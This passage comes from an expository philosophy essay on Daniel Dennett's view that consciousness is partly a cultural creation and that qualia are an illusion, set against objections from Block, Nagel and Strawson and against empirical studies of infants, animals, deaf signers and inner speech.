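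Sedivy presents the two accounts as parts of one theory. The drafts compete, the winners form a single narrative, and this narrative is the sequence of states the virtual machine goes through. The habit of asking oneself questions affects which drafts win. For example, the memory of the café might have had no influence if the woman had not asked herself about her keys.

The accounts differ, however, on creatures without language. Suppose a dog hears a shelf collapse, stops eating, runs out of the room and avoids that room for a week. The noise has had a lasting influence on the dog's memory and behaviour, so it seems to have achieved cerebral celebrity. But the dog has no learned habit of asking itself questions, so it lacks the virtual machine. Dennett's phrase "in the fullest sense" leaves open whether the dog was conscious of the noise in some lesser sense.

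### Block's dilemma

The philosopher Ned Block thought that Dennett had conflated several kinds of consciousness. In *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, Block called consciousness a "mongrel notion" and challenged Dennett to say which kind culture creates. He compared Dennett to Aristotle, who used one concept of velocity for both average velocity and velocity at an instant. Block considered each kind of consciousness in turn and found the claim that culture creates it false, unsupported or trivial.

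Block began with phenomenal consciousness, or experience itself. He accepted that culture influences it. In an example he borrowed from Dennett, someone discovers a lost Bach cantata whose first seven notes match those of "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer". Modern listeners could not hear it as people in Bach's Leipzig would have.

Block argued that culture can influence consciousness without creating it, just as it influences feet. People who have always gone barefoot in the Himalayas have different feet from people who have spent their lives in narrow high heels, but nobody concludes that culture creates feet. He added that children acquire culture by seeing and hearing, so they must be able to see and hear first. He thought we should not even take seriously the question of whether Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, first experienced eating or smelling at seven, when she began to learn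 language.

Keller was less certain. In *The World I Live In* (1908), she described the years before her teacher arrived as an "unconscious, yet conscious time of nothingness". Her account is weak evidence, because she was writing as an adult about her early childhood, and she had been able to see and hear until she was 19 months old. But it suggests that Block was too quick to dismiss the question.

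The second kind is access consciousness. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, defined it as the availability of a content for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. People with blindsight lack it for part of their visual field. They say they see nothing there, but can often guess correctly what the object is. They can reason from this information only after hearing themselves guess.

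Block thought that dogs have access consciousness, because they use what they perceive to guide what they do. To him, finding that culture creates it would be as astonishing as finding that cats are space aliens. He did not claim that babies are born with it, since biological traits such as teeth can appear after birth. He also pointed out that access consciousness is the kind closest to what Dennett called cerebral celebrity, so Dennett's official account seemed to describe something that culture does not create.

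Block next considered monitoring consciousness, which means having thoughts about one's own mental states. A child who says "Carry me, my leg hurts" has such a thought. Although people in some cultures may be less introspective than in others, Block doubted that there had ever been a healthy human population whose children could not think this, and Dennett had offered no evidence of one.

Minimal self-consciousness is the ability to think about oneself in any way. Here Block agreed that experiments could settle the question. Researchers have put coloured spots on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees and later placed them in front of a mirror. Those aged 7 to 15 usually tried to wipe the spot off, which human children begin to do in the middle of their second year. Chimpanzees have also learned to guide an arm towards bananas by watching it on closed-circuit television, which Dennett himself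 called "a decidedly non-trivial bit of self-recognition".

Block also cited Marc Hauser's unpublished finding that small monkeys called tamarins passed a version of the mirror test after he dyed their hair. Hauser and his colleagues reported in 2001 that they could not reproduce it. The chimpanzees are still enough for Block's argument, since they seem able to think about themselves without human language.

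The last kind is more sophisticated. People can think of themselves as an indivisible self or, as Dennett preferred, as a federation of smaller parts. Block agreed that this requires culture, but considered the point trivial. People also need culture to think of themselves as the chairman of a department, because that requires the concept of a chairman.

Block's case is stronger for access consciousness than for phenomenal consciousness, because dogs clearly meet his definition of access. His case for phenomenal consciousness relied mainly on what he hoped was "just obvious to virtually everyone", which could not persuade Dennett.

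### Dennett's reply

In *Get Real*, Dennett answered that it is neither obvious nor true that the way things look and smell to people is a basic biological fact. He complained that Block, instead of arguing against his hypothesis, had told readers not to take it seriously.

He also rejected Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access. An itch has to be an itch for someone, so that person must have some kind of access to it. The question is then what kind of access is enough for consciousness. Dennett imagined an anaesthetised monkey whose eyes still move in response to colours. Part of its brain has access to the colours, but this hardly seems enough to make the monkey conscious of them.

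His main argument was that biology does not guarantee cerebral celebrity, which he illustrated with the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's example of how a snake hunts. The snake uses sight or heat to strike a mouse, smell to find it afterwards, and touch to locate its head before swallowing it. Even if the mouse dies in front of the snake's eyes, the snake follows the scent trail to find it. A boa can hold a mouse in its coils and still search for it by smell.

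The snake's nervous system contains information about where the mouse is, but the part that needs it cannot use it. Dennett proposed that humans gradually acquire the connections that snakes lack, largely from culture, by learning language and concepts, rather than being born with them. He called these connections "software links, not hardware links". He concluded that cerebral celebrity is consciousness and that it is "in part, a cultural creation".

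The snake shows that a nervous system can work without connecting its senses in this way, but not that culture supplies the connections in humans. A dog that hears its owner's car may run to the window to look for the owner, so what it hears guides what it looks for. Evolution and the dog's own learning must have made this possible without language, and they could do the same for a human infant.

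Block and Dennett also disagreed about colour vision. Block cited Eleanor Rosch's research on the Dani of New Guinea, who have only two colour words. They still found it easier to learn names for typical colours, such as a clear blue, than for intermediate ones, such as greenish blue. When Rosch asked them to learn names for odd combinations of colours, some wanted to leave the study. Dennett asked in reply why nobody ran the same experiments on other mammals. He thought that animals' nervous systems distinguish many colours without giving the animals access to all those distinctions.

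Neither argument is decisive. The Dani have a language and a culture, so their results show at most that people can experience colours without words for them. Other mammals could not learn colour names as the Dani did, whatever their experience of colour, so the lack of such experiments is not evidence about animal experience.

Dennett did make one clear concession, about his earlier defense of the psychologist Julian Jaynes. Jaynes had argued that consciousness began in about 1400 BC. Block had objected that Jaynes confused consciousness with the concept of consciousness, as if there had been no gravity until Newton thought of it. Dennett had replied that some things, such as right and wrong, depend on people having certain concepts, and had written that nobody can be conscious without the concept of consciousness.

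In *Get Real*, Dennett called this claim "bravado" and withdrew it, saying only that consciousness requires a family of concepts, which need not include the concept of consciousness. He also argued that consciousness does not depend on any particular culture, since human cultures had provided what it needs for tens or even hundreds of thousands of years.

To test his claim, Dennett imagined people who grow up in complete isolation, with no language and no mother to feed or cuddle them. He doubted that seeing or smelling would be like much of anything for them, or at least that it would be much like what it is for us. But these people would lack affection, play and most kinds of stimulation as well as culture, so neglect could explain any large difference between their minds and ours.

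Block also rejected the more modest version of the claim. In *Ridiculing social constructivism about phenomenal consciousness* (1999), he contrasted money with leukemia. Money exists only because people treat certain things as money, so culture constitutes it. Culture can at most influence leukemia, for example by exposing people to harmful chemicals. Block thought it ridiculous to suppose that culture constitutes phenomenal consciousness "even in part".

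Reading is an example of an ability that culture partly constitutes. It depends on eyes and brains that evolved long before writing, but also on a script, which culture provides. Dennett's virtual machine is similar, because the adult habit of asking oneself a question in words, keeping the answer in mind and acting on it depends on a learned language. This claim is substantive because people might have been born able to question themselves just as well without words.

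Dennett's claim is therefore defensible if "consciousness" means this adult ability, but much less plausible if it means experiences such as how colours look and how pain feels. Dennett would have replied that such experiences are only abilities and reactions. That reply depends on his arguments against qualia, and the theory of memes does not support it.

### Infants and other animals

If consciousness required the whole virtual machine, newborn babies and all nonhuman animals would lack it. The philosopher Michael Lockwood considered this an obvious objection, since he thought all mammals, and probably all birds, reptiles and amphibians, are conscious. Dennett (1993), in *Living on the Edge*, agreed that animals and infants seem to be conscious but asked what it means to say they are.

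Dennett suggested that animal pain might be real and morally important but unconscious. People's certainty that it is conscious might reflect what he called the "Beatrix Potter syndrome", after the author of children's stories about rabbits in jackets. He was equally cautious about infants. William James had described a baby's experience as a "blooming, buzzing confusion". Dennett accepted that a baby's brain is partly unorganised, but called it "the merest presumption" that the baby experiences this disorder at all.

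Dennett explained his doubts by comparing people with bats. Many processes go on in a person's brain at once, and we could tell a different story about each. The person's own story is, roughly, the one the person would tell if asked. A bat's brain also contains many processes, but a bat cannot tell a story. Dennett therefore saw no basis for assuming that one of the stories we could tell about those processes captures what it is like to be the bat.

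Dennett did not claim that bats are unconscious. He recommended first developing a theory of adult human consciousness and then finding out which of its features other creatures share. He expected this approach to show that no sharp line divides conscious creatures from the rest. Asking whether all mammals are conscious would then be like asking whether any birds are wise.

Dennett's suggestion about pain does not fit well with this view. If there is no line between conscious and unconscious creatures, he had no clear reason to call a dog's pain unconscious. He could say only that it has fewer of the effects that pain has in adult humans. And if the dog's pain matters morally, at least some of what makes pain matter does not come from culture.

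Some researchers now study animals much as he recommended. Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo described this "marker method" in *Science* in 2025. Scientists identify features that go with conscious processing in humans and then look for similar features in other species.

Sid Kouider and colleagues had already applied similar reasoning to infants in 2013. When adults consciously see a picture that appears only briefly, their brains show a distinctive response after about 300 milliseconds. The researchers showed faces very briefly to 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months and recorded their brain activity. All three age groups showed a similar response, which began after about 750 milliseconds in the older infants. In the youngest, it was weaker and began after about 900 milliseconds.

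Andreas Nieder and colleagues reported a comparable result for two crows in 2020. They trained the birds to signal whether they had seen a faint light. Some neurons responded at first to the strength of the light, but their later activity matched whether the crow reported seeing it.

Both studies bear on access consciousness, and therefore on cerebral celebrity. Five-month-old infants do not yet talk, and crows never acquire human language, so neither could have acquired this kind of access by learning to talk to themselves. The slower response in younger infants is compatible with Dennett's view that access develops gradually, but brain growth could also explain it. The studies are evidence about phenomenal consciousness only if the measured brain activity accompanies experience in infants and crows as it does in human adults.

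### Growing up without a shared language

Some deaf people in Nicaragua provide a much better test than Dennett's imaginary isolated humans. Nicaraguan Sign Language emerged when a centre for special education in Managua brought deaf children together in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The first children created a simple form of the language among themselves, and later children developed it further.

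Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, followed adolescent and adult signers for two years. They counted signs for mental states, such as "know" and "think", and tested whether the signers understood that someone can have a false belief. The test, as Scientific American describes it, used a series of pictures so that it needed little language. Two boys put a toy under a bed, one of them leaves, and the other moves the toy. Someone who understands false beliefs will expect the boy who left to look under the bed when he comes back.

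Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states and failed the test. Those whose language developed during the two years also improved at understanding false beliefs. Pyers and Senghas concluded that decades of social experience had not been enough without language.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied homesigners, who have even less language. Homesigners are deaf people who have never learned a sign language and communicate with their hearing families through their own gestures. They compared four homesigners, averaging about 31 years old, with six of the first signers from Managua and eight hearing Spanish speakers who had hardly been to school.

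In one task, the experimenter held up two pictures back to back, so that the participant might see a cat while the experimenter saw a cap. All the homesigners correctly indicated what both they and the experimenter saw. They also did as well as the other groups at working out how an object looked from another position, and at remembering what a photograph showed after the scene itself had changed. But they did worse on tests of false belief. Lack of schooling is unlikely to explain this, because the Spanish speakers had also had hardly any. However, some people in both comparison groups failed these tests too, and the sample of four homesigners is very small.

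Gagne, Goico and colleagues describe the same pattern in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (2018). Adult homesigners with at least 25 years of life experience can take another person's visual perspective, but show only a limited understanding of false beliefs.

The homesigners clearly had access consciousness, since they could use what they saw to answer questions and could even work out what someone else saw. The results are strong evidence that this kind of consciousness doesn't depend on a shared language. They are weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on culture in general, because homesigners grow up in families and learn many customs and skills from them.

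The false-belief tests bear only indirectly on monitoring consciousness, because they concern other people's beliefs. To understand that a belief can be false, someone has to think of it as a belief rather than simply as a fact. Someone who cannot do this for others might also be unable to think that her own beliefs could be wrong. Recognizing that one's own beliefs could be wrong is more demanding than Block's example of a child who thinks that her leg hurts, and less trivial than his example of the chairman, since it was not obvious in advance that people need language for it. Dennett could claim with some justification that culture helps to create this more advanced kind of monitoring.

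Other research on deaf people has had mixed results. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reviews studies in which deaf children with delayed language were also late to understand false beliefs, even when the tests needed hardly any words. But *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of deaf young adults in which the age they learned to sign did not predict how well they understood other minds. The reviewers warned that the study's tests may have depended on written language.

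### People with little inner speech

If talking to oneself is the main habit that makes up the virtual machine, people who rarely do it should think differently. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) tested this with adults from a pool of 1,037 who had answered a questionnaire about how they think. They compared 47 who reported a lot of inner speech with 46 who reported little.

In the first task, participants read five words one after another and then typed them in the same order. In the second, they looked at pictures of two objects, such as a bone and a cone, and decided whether the objects' names rhymed.

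| | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Words recalled in the right position, out of five (average of three word lists) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Correct when the names rhymed and had similar spellings | 92% | 84% |
| Correct when the names rhymed but had different spellings | 84% | 78% |

People with less inner speech made more mistakes in both tasks, though they were not significantly slower at judging rhymes. The difference in accuracy disappeared among those who said they had talked aloud during the tasks. This fits Dennett's account rather well, because he thought talking to oneself began as talking aloud and that both serve the same purpose.

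The groups did equally well in two other tasks. In one, they alternated between adding 3 and subtracting 3, sometimes with no reminder of which came next. In the other, they decided whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that people without an inner voice may use other strategies. Some participants said they had tapped with one finger for one kind of task and a different finger for another.

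These results concern access consciousness, specifically how well people keep words and sounds available for use. They do not show that people with little inner speech have less vivid experiences or are less aware of themselves. They also cannot show what a mind without culture would be like, since all the participants had learned a language.

Researchers disagree about whether some people have no inner speech at all. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepted that the differences between the groups were an original finding but argued that nobody had shown that such people exist. *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* replied to both papers that the absence of inner speech is a matter of experience, so researchers need methods that describe people's experiences faithfully.

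Dennett could accept all these results, because he called talking to oneself only a "prime example" of the habits that organise thought. Tapping a finger as a reminder could be another. But if people can also organise their thoughts with habits they invent themselves, the virtual machine does not depend on any particular set of memes. The more such substitutes researchers find, the less of the machine's design Dennett can attribute to cultural evolution.

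## The illusion of qualia and where it comes from

Culture may give people the habit of questioning themselves in words, but it is much harder to believe that it gives them the taste of coffee or the feel of a headache. Dennett thought that tastes and feelings are abilities and reactions, with no additional private quality. He still had to explain why there seems to be one, even to him. In a 2013 passage that Strawson quotes against him, Dennett wrote that consciousness can "sort of seem" to include a private glow that no robot would have, but he had learned not to trust this hunch.

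### Coffee tasters and inner screens

*Quining Qualia* argues against private qualities of experience with a story about two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who used to enjoy their company's coffee and no longer do. Chase says the coffee tastes the same but he has stopped liking the taste. Sanborn says he would still like the old taste but no longer gets it, because his sense of taste has changed. Dennett argues that neither man can tell by introspection whether he is right. The taste could have shifted slowly for Chase while his memory of it shifted too. Physiologists might help, but then the tasters would need outside evidence about something they were supposed to know directly.

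This is a good argument against certainty about how tastes compare over the years, but it has less force against someone attending to a single sip. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, point out that both Dennett and believers in qualia can accommodate the tasters' reports. Dennett treated the lack of a decisive test as a reason to do without qualia, but this did not convince the believers.

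Dennett (2015), in *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, argued instead from the workings of the nervous system. Light on the retina produces electrical pulses in the optic nerve, and sounds and smells produce similar pulses in other nerves. Engineers call such a change of medium transduction. Dennett saw no reason for the brain to turn the pulses back into inner colours and sounds, as a television does, though the idea is tempting. Something would have to turn these into pulses again before the person could speak or act on them. A military drone could search the digital signal from its camera for red crosses, so as not to fire on ambulances, without needing a screen inside it.

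The argument works against an inner screen, but not everyone who believes in qualia believes in such a screen. Strawson, a materialist, holds that experience consists entirely of events in the brain. He thinks physics describes only the structure of those events, and that people learn something more about their nature by having experiences. He can therefore agree that the pulses never turn into anything else.

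### Hume's strange inversion

Anyone who stares at a picture of the American flag in complementary colours and then looks at a white wall will seem to see red stripes. There is no red stripe on the wall or in the brain. Most people feel that there must be one somewhere to cause them to think they see it. Dennett argued that the brain's judgment that there is a red stripe comes first, and that nothing else has to be red or striped for the stripe to seem to be there.

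Dennett took this kind of reversal from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume argued that when a ball breaks a window, people see only one event followed by another. Because they have seen many such sequences, they expect the second event when they see the first, and they mistake this feeling of expectation for something they see in the world, the ball making the glass break. Dennett called the idea "Hume's strange inversion" and grouped it with two others: Darwin's explanation of design without a designer, and Alan Turing's demonstration that a machine could do arithmetic without understanding it. In *Comment on Schliesser*, Dennett (2018) agreed that Hume's inversion is only a "second cousin" of these. Darwin and Turing explained how competence arises, whereas Hume explained why people look for something in the wrong place.

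Nothing in the chemistry of sugar is sweet apart from its effect on creatures whose nervous systems evolved to seek it out, yet people suppose that they like honey because it is sweet. Similarly, a baby's face triggers an urge to cuddle and protect, which adults also expect to feel. When the urge comes as expected, the brain treats this as confirmation that the baby had a property, cuteness, all along.

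Dennett thought that people notice things, as well as react to them, because they have expectations about their own responses. The control system of a bank of lifts has to distinguish floors and calls, but it has no such expectations. If people were like that, babies' faces would still make them protective, but nobody would remark that a baby was cute.

Colours are harder to explain, because nobody has a standard urge on seeing navy blue. Dennett replied with a thought experiment about Mr Clapgras, who wakes up with all his emotional reactions to colours reversed. He can still name and sort colours correctly, but food looks so disgusting that he has to eat blindfolded, and a fresh egg in the pan no longer makes him smile. He is surprised, so he must have expected something else. Dennett concluded that colours too come with expectations, which people notice only when those expectations are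 not met.

The story shows that such expectations exist, but not that a colour's look consists of them. Two shades of green can leave someone equally unmoved and still look different. Dennett could reply that the person still reacts to the shades differently in other ways, such as by matching one to a leaf and the other to a bottle. A believer in qualia will say that people match the shades differently because the shades look different, so it remains open whether the difference in look causes these reactions or consists of them.

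In some cases the judgement clearly does come first. If a red disc flashes on a screen and a green one then flashes beside it, people see a single disc that moves across and turns green on the way. The brain could not have predicted the green disc, so it must have registered it before producing the change of colour. Dennett also told a story about Ned Block taking a test in which words flashed to the left or right of centre. Block said the words on the left had looked blurry. Dennett asked whether they had been hard to read because they were blurry, or had seemed blurry because they were hard to read. Block agreed that he could not tell by introspection.

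These cases show that the brain's conclusions affect how things look, but not whether looking a certain way is anything more than a conclusion. A brain that had registered the green disc could then produce a felt experience of movement, and the order of events would be the same.

### Desktops and folders

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett extended this account to the whole everyday world. He borrowed the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between the manifest image, which is the world of people, colours, voices and haircuts, and the scientific image, which is the world of molecules and electrons. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in 2017, quoted Dennett's view that each species' manifest image is a user illusion that evolution designed to suit its users. The folder that a computer user drags across the screen is a similar illusion,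 because nothing inside the machine resembles it.

The folder icon on a computer screen corresponds to something, because dragging it moves the files. Dennett similarly wrote that the things in the manifest image are "not mere fictions" but versions of what exists, and he called them real patterns. By that standard, the felt quality of a headache might also be a version of something real. Dennett could accept this as long as nobody claimed too much for it. A user can correctly say that her letters are in the folder, but she would be wrong to insist that the computer contains a small tan object. Dennett thought that philosophers who believe in qualia make the same kind of mistake.

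Dennett therefore uses "illusion" for two things. One is the simplified access everyone has to what goes on in their own brain. The other is the conclusion, which only some people draw, that this access acquaints them with special inner properties. Dennett called that conclusion "a philosopher's illusion" in his exchange with Strawson. The simplified access and the conclusion may have different origins.

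Dennett also explained that tastes and colours seem too simple to describe because introspection is coarse. He suggested that if human vision were as coarse as human smell, the whole sky would just "go all birdish" for a moment when a bird passed, and we would not see a shape with wings. With training, music lovers and wine enthusiasts learn to pick out the parts of what once struck them as a single indescribable quality. This is strong evidence that some qualities are indescribable only for a given person at a given time, but it does not show that a trained person could describe everything.

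### The objection that someone must be fooled

Nagel objected that every illusion is itself a conscious experience, so consciousness cannot be an illusion. Nagel (2023) made the point again in *What Daniel Dennett gets wrong*. When he bites into a bar of chocolate, it seems undeniable to him that the taste really has the quality he is aware of. In *The Consciousness Deniers* (2018), published in The New York Review of Books, Strawson gave the example of a hypnotist who makes someone feel intense pain without any injury. He argued that the pain is real, because "to seem to feel pain is to be in pain".

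Dennett replied that being fooled is having a false belief. A child can believe in Santa Claus although there is no Santa Claus, and people can likewise believe that their experience contains red stripes with a special inner redness when it does not. By 2007 he was arguing that there are "no real seemings" in addition to such judgements, which are about qualia in the way that novels are about their characters.

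Strawson and Dennett use "seem" differently. Strawson means how things feel, and he counts a feeling as already an experience, while Dennett means what some part of the brain concludes. A straight stick half under water appears at first to support Strawson, because it still looks bent to people who firmly believe it is straight. Dennett could answer that the visual system reaches its own conclusion, which the person overrules. This account is possible, but it relies on judgements that the person does not make.

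Pain is the hardest case for Dennett, because a patient who calmly judged that she was in agony but felt nothing would not be in agony. But his account of pain also includes reactions such as fear, a desperate wish for the pain to stop and an inability to think about anything else. Strawson claimed that if Dennett was right, nobody had ever really suffered. Dennett called this a misrepresentation. Strawson's conclusion does not follow from Dennett's account, since these reactions are real and may be what makes pain bad.

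Dennett also compared Strawson to cancer patients who think they know something fundamental about their cancer because it is theirs. Having a disease does not reveal its nature. But a tumour can be very different from how it feels, and Strawson claims that a pain cannot, so the comparison assumes the point in dispute. Nagel described that point clearly in his answer to a letter from Black, a bioengineer. He accepted that activity in neurons causes experience but doubted that the activity, if purely physical, is experience.

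Dennett had a better argument from experiments on what people fail to notice. John Grimes showed people colour photographs and changed a large feature of each one while their eyes were moving. When a bright blue lake turned black, half of them missed it. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, sets out the dilemma Dennett drew from such results. Suppose someone at first misses a colour change in a picture. If the colour quality in her experience changed before she noticed, people do not know their own qualia directly. If it did not, their qualia seem to depend on their judgements.

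A believer in qualia can accept the first answer and give up the claim to direct and certain knowledge. Qualia would then lose one of the four features that Dennett attacked in 1988 and be less mysterious. The dilemma does not affect Nagel's example of tasting chocolate, because he is paying attention to the taste. Amber Ross, another defender of illusionism, grants that it is very hard to describe someone who is wrong about an experience while attending to it. Nagel would say this is because people are directly aware of such experiences. Ross infers that people's beliefs determine what such an experience is like, so what it is like is not a reality independent of those beliefs.

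If the arguments end in a stand-off, much depends on how far to trust the feeling that qualia obviously exist. Williams and Barwich defend Dennett against the charge that he ignored this feeling. On their reading, he held that science may revise any intuition or concept, and that an intuition about experience is something to explain, not yet a reason to believe it. They note that fellow naturalists Patricia Churchland and V. S. Ramachandran also accused him of bias, because they thought his engineering intuitions had led him to dismiss evidence that the brain fills in the gap left by the eye's blind spot.

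Their defence rebuts the charge of carelessness, but it will mainly persuade readers who already agree that a theory of mind should fit the rest of current science. Nagel thinks that science will have to expand to include experience, so he doesn't see a poor fit with present-day physics as an objection.

### Who interprets the first judgement

Dennett's reply treats the illusion as a false belief, so it depends on his theory of belief. According to that theory, Anna believes that she has qualia if an interpreter, say Ben, could predict her behaviour by supposing that she believes this. To do this, Ben must have beliefs about Anna, which he has only if someone could interpret him, and so on without end.

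Dennett avoided the regress because he did not require every belief to have an actual interpreter. He required only a pattern that someone could use, and patterns exist whether or not anyone has found them. Anna could therefore be wrong about her own mind even if she were the last person alive.

A related but more serious difficulty arises if two interpretations of a person can be equally good, as Dennett thought in Ella's case. There might then be no fact about whether Anna judges her chocolate to have a private quality or merely likes it and says so. Dennett could accept that, but few people would agree that how the chocolate tastes to Anna could depend on which interpretation of her behaviour works best.

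In *Get Real*, Dennett discussed a different tension that Lynne Rudder Baker had found in his views. He thought she had explained well why the patterns that make up a person's beliefs need not be repeated inside the brain. Yet he also proposed to check what people say about their consciousness against events in their brains, which seem irrelevant if the patterns need not be repeated there.

Dennett called his method for studying consciousness heterophenomenology. Researchers first collect what people say about their experience and treat it as a record of how things seem to them, without assuming that it is true. They then investigate what actually happened. In his example, a woman called Eve reports that she was suddenly conscious of not being alone in the house. If researchers find a brain event at that moment with roughly the content "Who's there?", they have confirmed her report. If a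 hidden camera shows her humming contentedly throughout, and her heart rate stayed steady, she probably made the story up afterwards.

Dennett answered Baker by applying the intentional stance "all the way in", to the parts of the brain. A group of neurons has the content "Who's there?" because it responds to other people's presence and sets off a general alarm, not because those words are written on any brain event. Interpreting the group as a lookout therefore makes its activity predictable. Similarly, someone might confirm a suspicion about a company's motives by finding out what its employees intended.

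This removes the inconsistency because both steps now use the same theory of content, but the two steps may still disagree. Baker asked what Dennett would conclude if neuroscientists found no brain event to match a conscious belief. Dennett replied that he would fear for his whole project, but would keep the intentional stance, which he knew worked, and try to explain why so many people held false beliefs about their own minds. His theory of belief could therefore hold even if his theory of consciousness failed, which is part of what Baker suspected.

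The answer also stretches the word "judgement". The philosopher Fred Dretske had objected that seeing a thimble is not judging anything in the ordinary sense. Dennett agreed and said he needed a non-ordinary sense, in which a system judges whenever it picks up and sorts information. His drone judges in this sense and could mistake a red kite for a red cross, but nobody would say it had an illusion about its inner life. To have the illusion of qualia, a system must also take its own states to be private and simple. People may get this view of their states from their genes or learn it from one another.

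### Whether the illusion is learned

Dennett gave both answers. The urge to cuddle babies and the taste for sugar are plainly products of genetic evolution. He also accepted that people might all be "natural born dualists", as the psychologist Paul Bloom had suggested, and he compared science to glasses that correct inborn short-sightedness.

His other explanation starts from Rossel Island, near New Guinea, where about three thousand people speak Yélî Dnye. The language has ninety distinct sounds and well over a thousand verb forms, and hardly any adult who moves to the island learns it. The linguist Stephen Levinson thinks it grew so complicated because the islanders rarely had to make themselves understood by outsiders, which would have led them to simplify it. Dennett speculated that the language people use for their own minds has been simplified in this way, by the need to make others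 understand. Descriptions of inner life that nobody else could follow would have died out, and the surviving ones would now limit what people can notice and report about themselves.

This hypothesis about memes explains why inner life seems to divide so neatly into things people can mention, which genes alone might not explain. But the process it describes would produce much the same result everywhere, since people in every culture need to understand one another. So even if all cultures turned out to believe in private qualities of experience, the belief could still be a product of culture. Finding cultures without the belief would be more informative, because a belief missing in some places is unlikely to be fully innate.

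Eric Schliesser, whose paper Dennett commented on in 2018, attributed the resistance to strange inversions to a mixture of biology and deeply entrenched memes. Dennett said the remark deserved a second look, but he did not say how much each contributes. Other philosophers and psychologists who think consciousness involves an illusion differ on how much they attribute to each.

| | What people get wrong | Where the mistake comes from | What memes contribute |
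|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | They think that inner qualities cause their judgements | Evolved reactions, and the need to talk about minds | Some of the simplification |
| Keith Frankish | They think that experiences have phenomenal properties | Left open, but perhaps built into introspection | Nothing essential |
| Nicholas Humphrey | Their sensations strike them as out of this world | Natural selection acting on the brain | Little in his later work |
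| Susan Blackmore | They think that a lasting self watches a stream of experience | Memes, and a mistake in introspection | A great deal |

Frankish agrees with Dennett on nearly everything but thinks the illusion may be partly like perception. The brain might have internal senses that monitor its own activity and misrepresent it. He borrows Humphrey's example of an object that looks like an impossible triangle from one angle. The visual system misrepresents the object's shape, yet seeing the impossible triangle is the best way to pick out objects of that kind. A false picture of one's own brain could be useful in the same way. Frankish adds that the illusion may persist in people who know it is false, as many visual illusions do.

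Humphrey has changed his emphasis. In 1987 he called consciousness a "socio-biological product" and argued that people picture their own minds in whatever way best helps them understand others. That is close to Dennett's view of Rossel Island. In *Soul Dust* (2011) he proposed that natural selection made sensations seem magical because creatures who find life enchanting try harder to stay alive. François Kammerer also traces the illusion to human biology. He suggests that people have an innate theory of how minds gain information, which makes it almost impossible to conceive of seeming to have an experience without having one.

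Memes matter most in Blackmore's account. In *The Meme Machine* (1999), she argued that an idea spreads more easily when someone adopts it as a personal conviction, because people defend and talk about what they believe. Over time, ideas tied to an "I" build up a false self, which she called the selfplex. Dennett considered the self a benign user illusion, but Blackmore thought that it made people unhappy and that they could reduce its influence by meditating.

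Blackmore (2016), in *Delusions of consciousness*, gives a different reason for the mistake, which does not depend on memes. Whenever people ask themselves whether they are conscious, the answer is yes, so they assume they have been conscious all along. Someone who kept opening the fridge to check the light might likewise conclude that it is always on. Blackmore was once climbing some steps when she asked herself what she had been conscious of a moment before, and remembered looking at her watch two steps earlier. She could not say whether she had been conscious of doing so at the time, and she thinks there is no answer.

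Blackmore's evidence comes from long practice at introspection, her own and that of hundreds of students. It is suggestive, but students who hear that the continuous self is a delusion may learn to report its absence, and that report would also be a meme. She does not count the feeling of cold fingers or the green of the trees as part of the delusion. If she is right, memes help explain why people believe in an inner observer, but the qualities that the observer supposedly experiences still need another explanation.

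### What ordinary people think

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "hard problem" to the question of why brain activity is accompanied by experience at all. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), he asked why people think there is a hard problem. Chalmers believes that phenomenal consciousness is real, but he accepts that even someone who disagrees has to explain why people say it poses a hard problem. An illusionist can go further and argue that if the explanation never mentions qualia, people have no good reason to believe in them. Chalmers returned to the matter in *Is the Hard Problem of Consciousness Universal?* (2020). If only people with a certain education find consciousness puzzling, the explanation may lie in their education, but if people everywhere do, it more probably lies in something all human minds share.

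In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and Chalmers, about 62% of the philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a hard problem of consciousness, and about 30% took the opposite view.

In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2010), Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery compared how philosophers and other people judge whether a robot has experiences. They described a simple robot called Jimmy, with a video camera for eyes, that correctly moves a red box when told to. In another version, the box gives the robot an electric shock, and the robot lets go and avoids it. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether Jimmy saw red or felt pain. People without philosophical training tended to say the robot saw red but did not feel pain. Philosophers were much less willing to say it saw red.

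For philosophers, the look of red and the feel of pain are both standard examples of qualia, so a robot without qualia should lack both. Ordinary people do not seem to group the two together. Sytsma and Machery suggested that people care instead about whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. Sytsma and Eyuphan Ozdemir extended the study across cultures and concluded in *No Problem* (2019) that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is not widespread.

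An obvious weakness of the robot study is that "see red" can simply mean detecting which box is red, and participants may have credited the robot with only that. They could still think that red looks a certain way to people but not to the robot.

Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo asked more directly about the limits of science in *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?* (2018). Across six studies, participants were more likely to judge a full scientific explanation impossible for things people know by introspection, such as feeling empathy, than for things like reaching for an object. This looks like the philosophers' intuition, but participants were also more doubtful about things that involve conscious will or that make humans seem exceptional. One example involving conscious will was acting immorally, which the researchers contrasted with having a headache, a much clearer case of a quale to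 philosophers.

On this evidence, many people feel that science will have trouble with the mind, but fewer believe that qualia cause the trouble. The belief about qualia may well spread through teaching, as memes do. The surveys provide little evidence about the simplified picture of experience that Dennett thought everyone has, because participants answered questions about robots and science, not about how their own experience seems to them.

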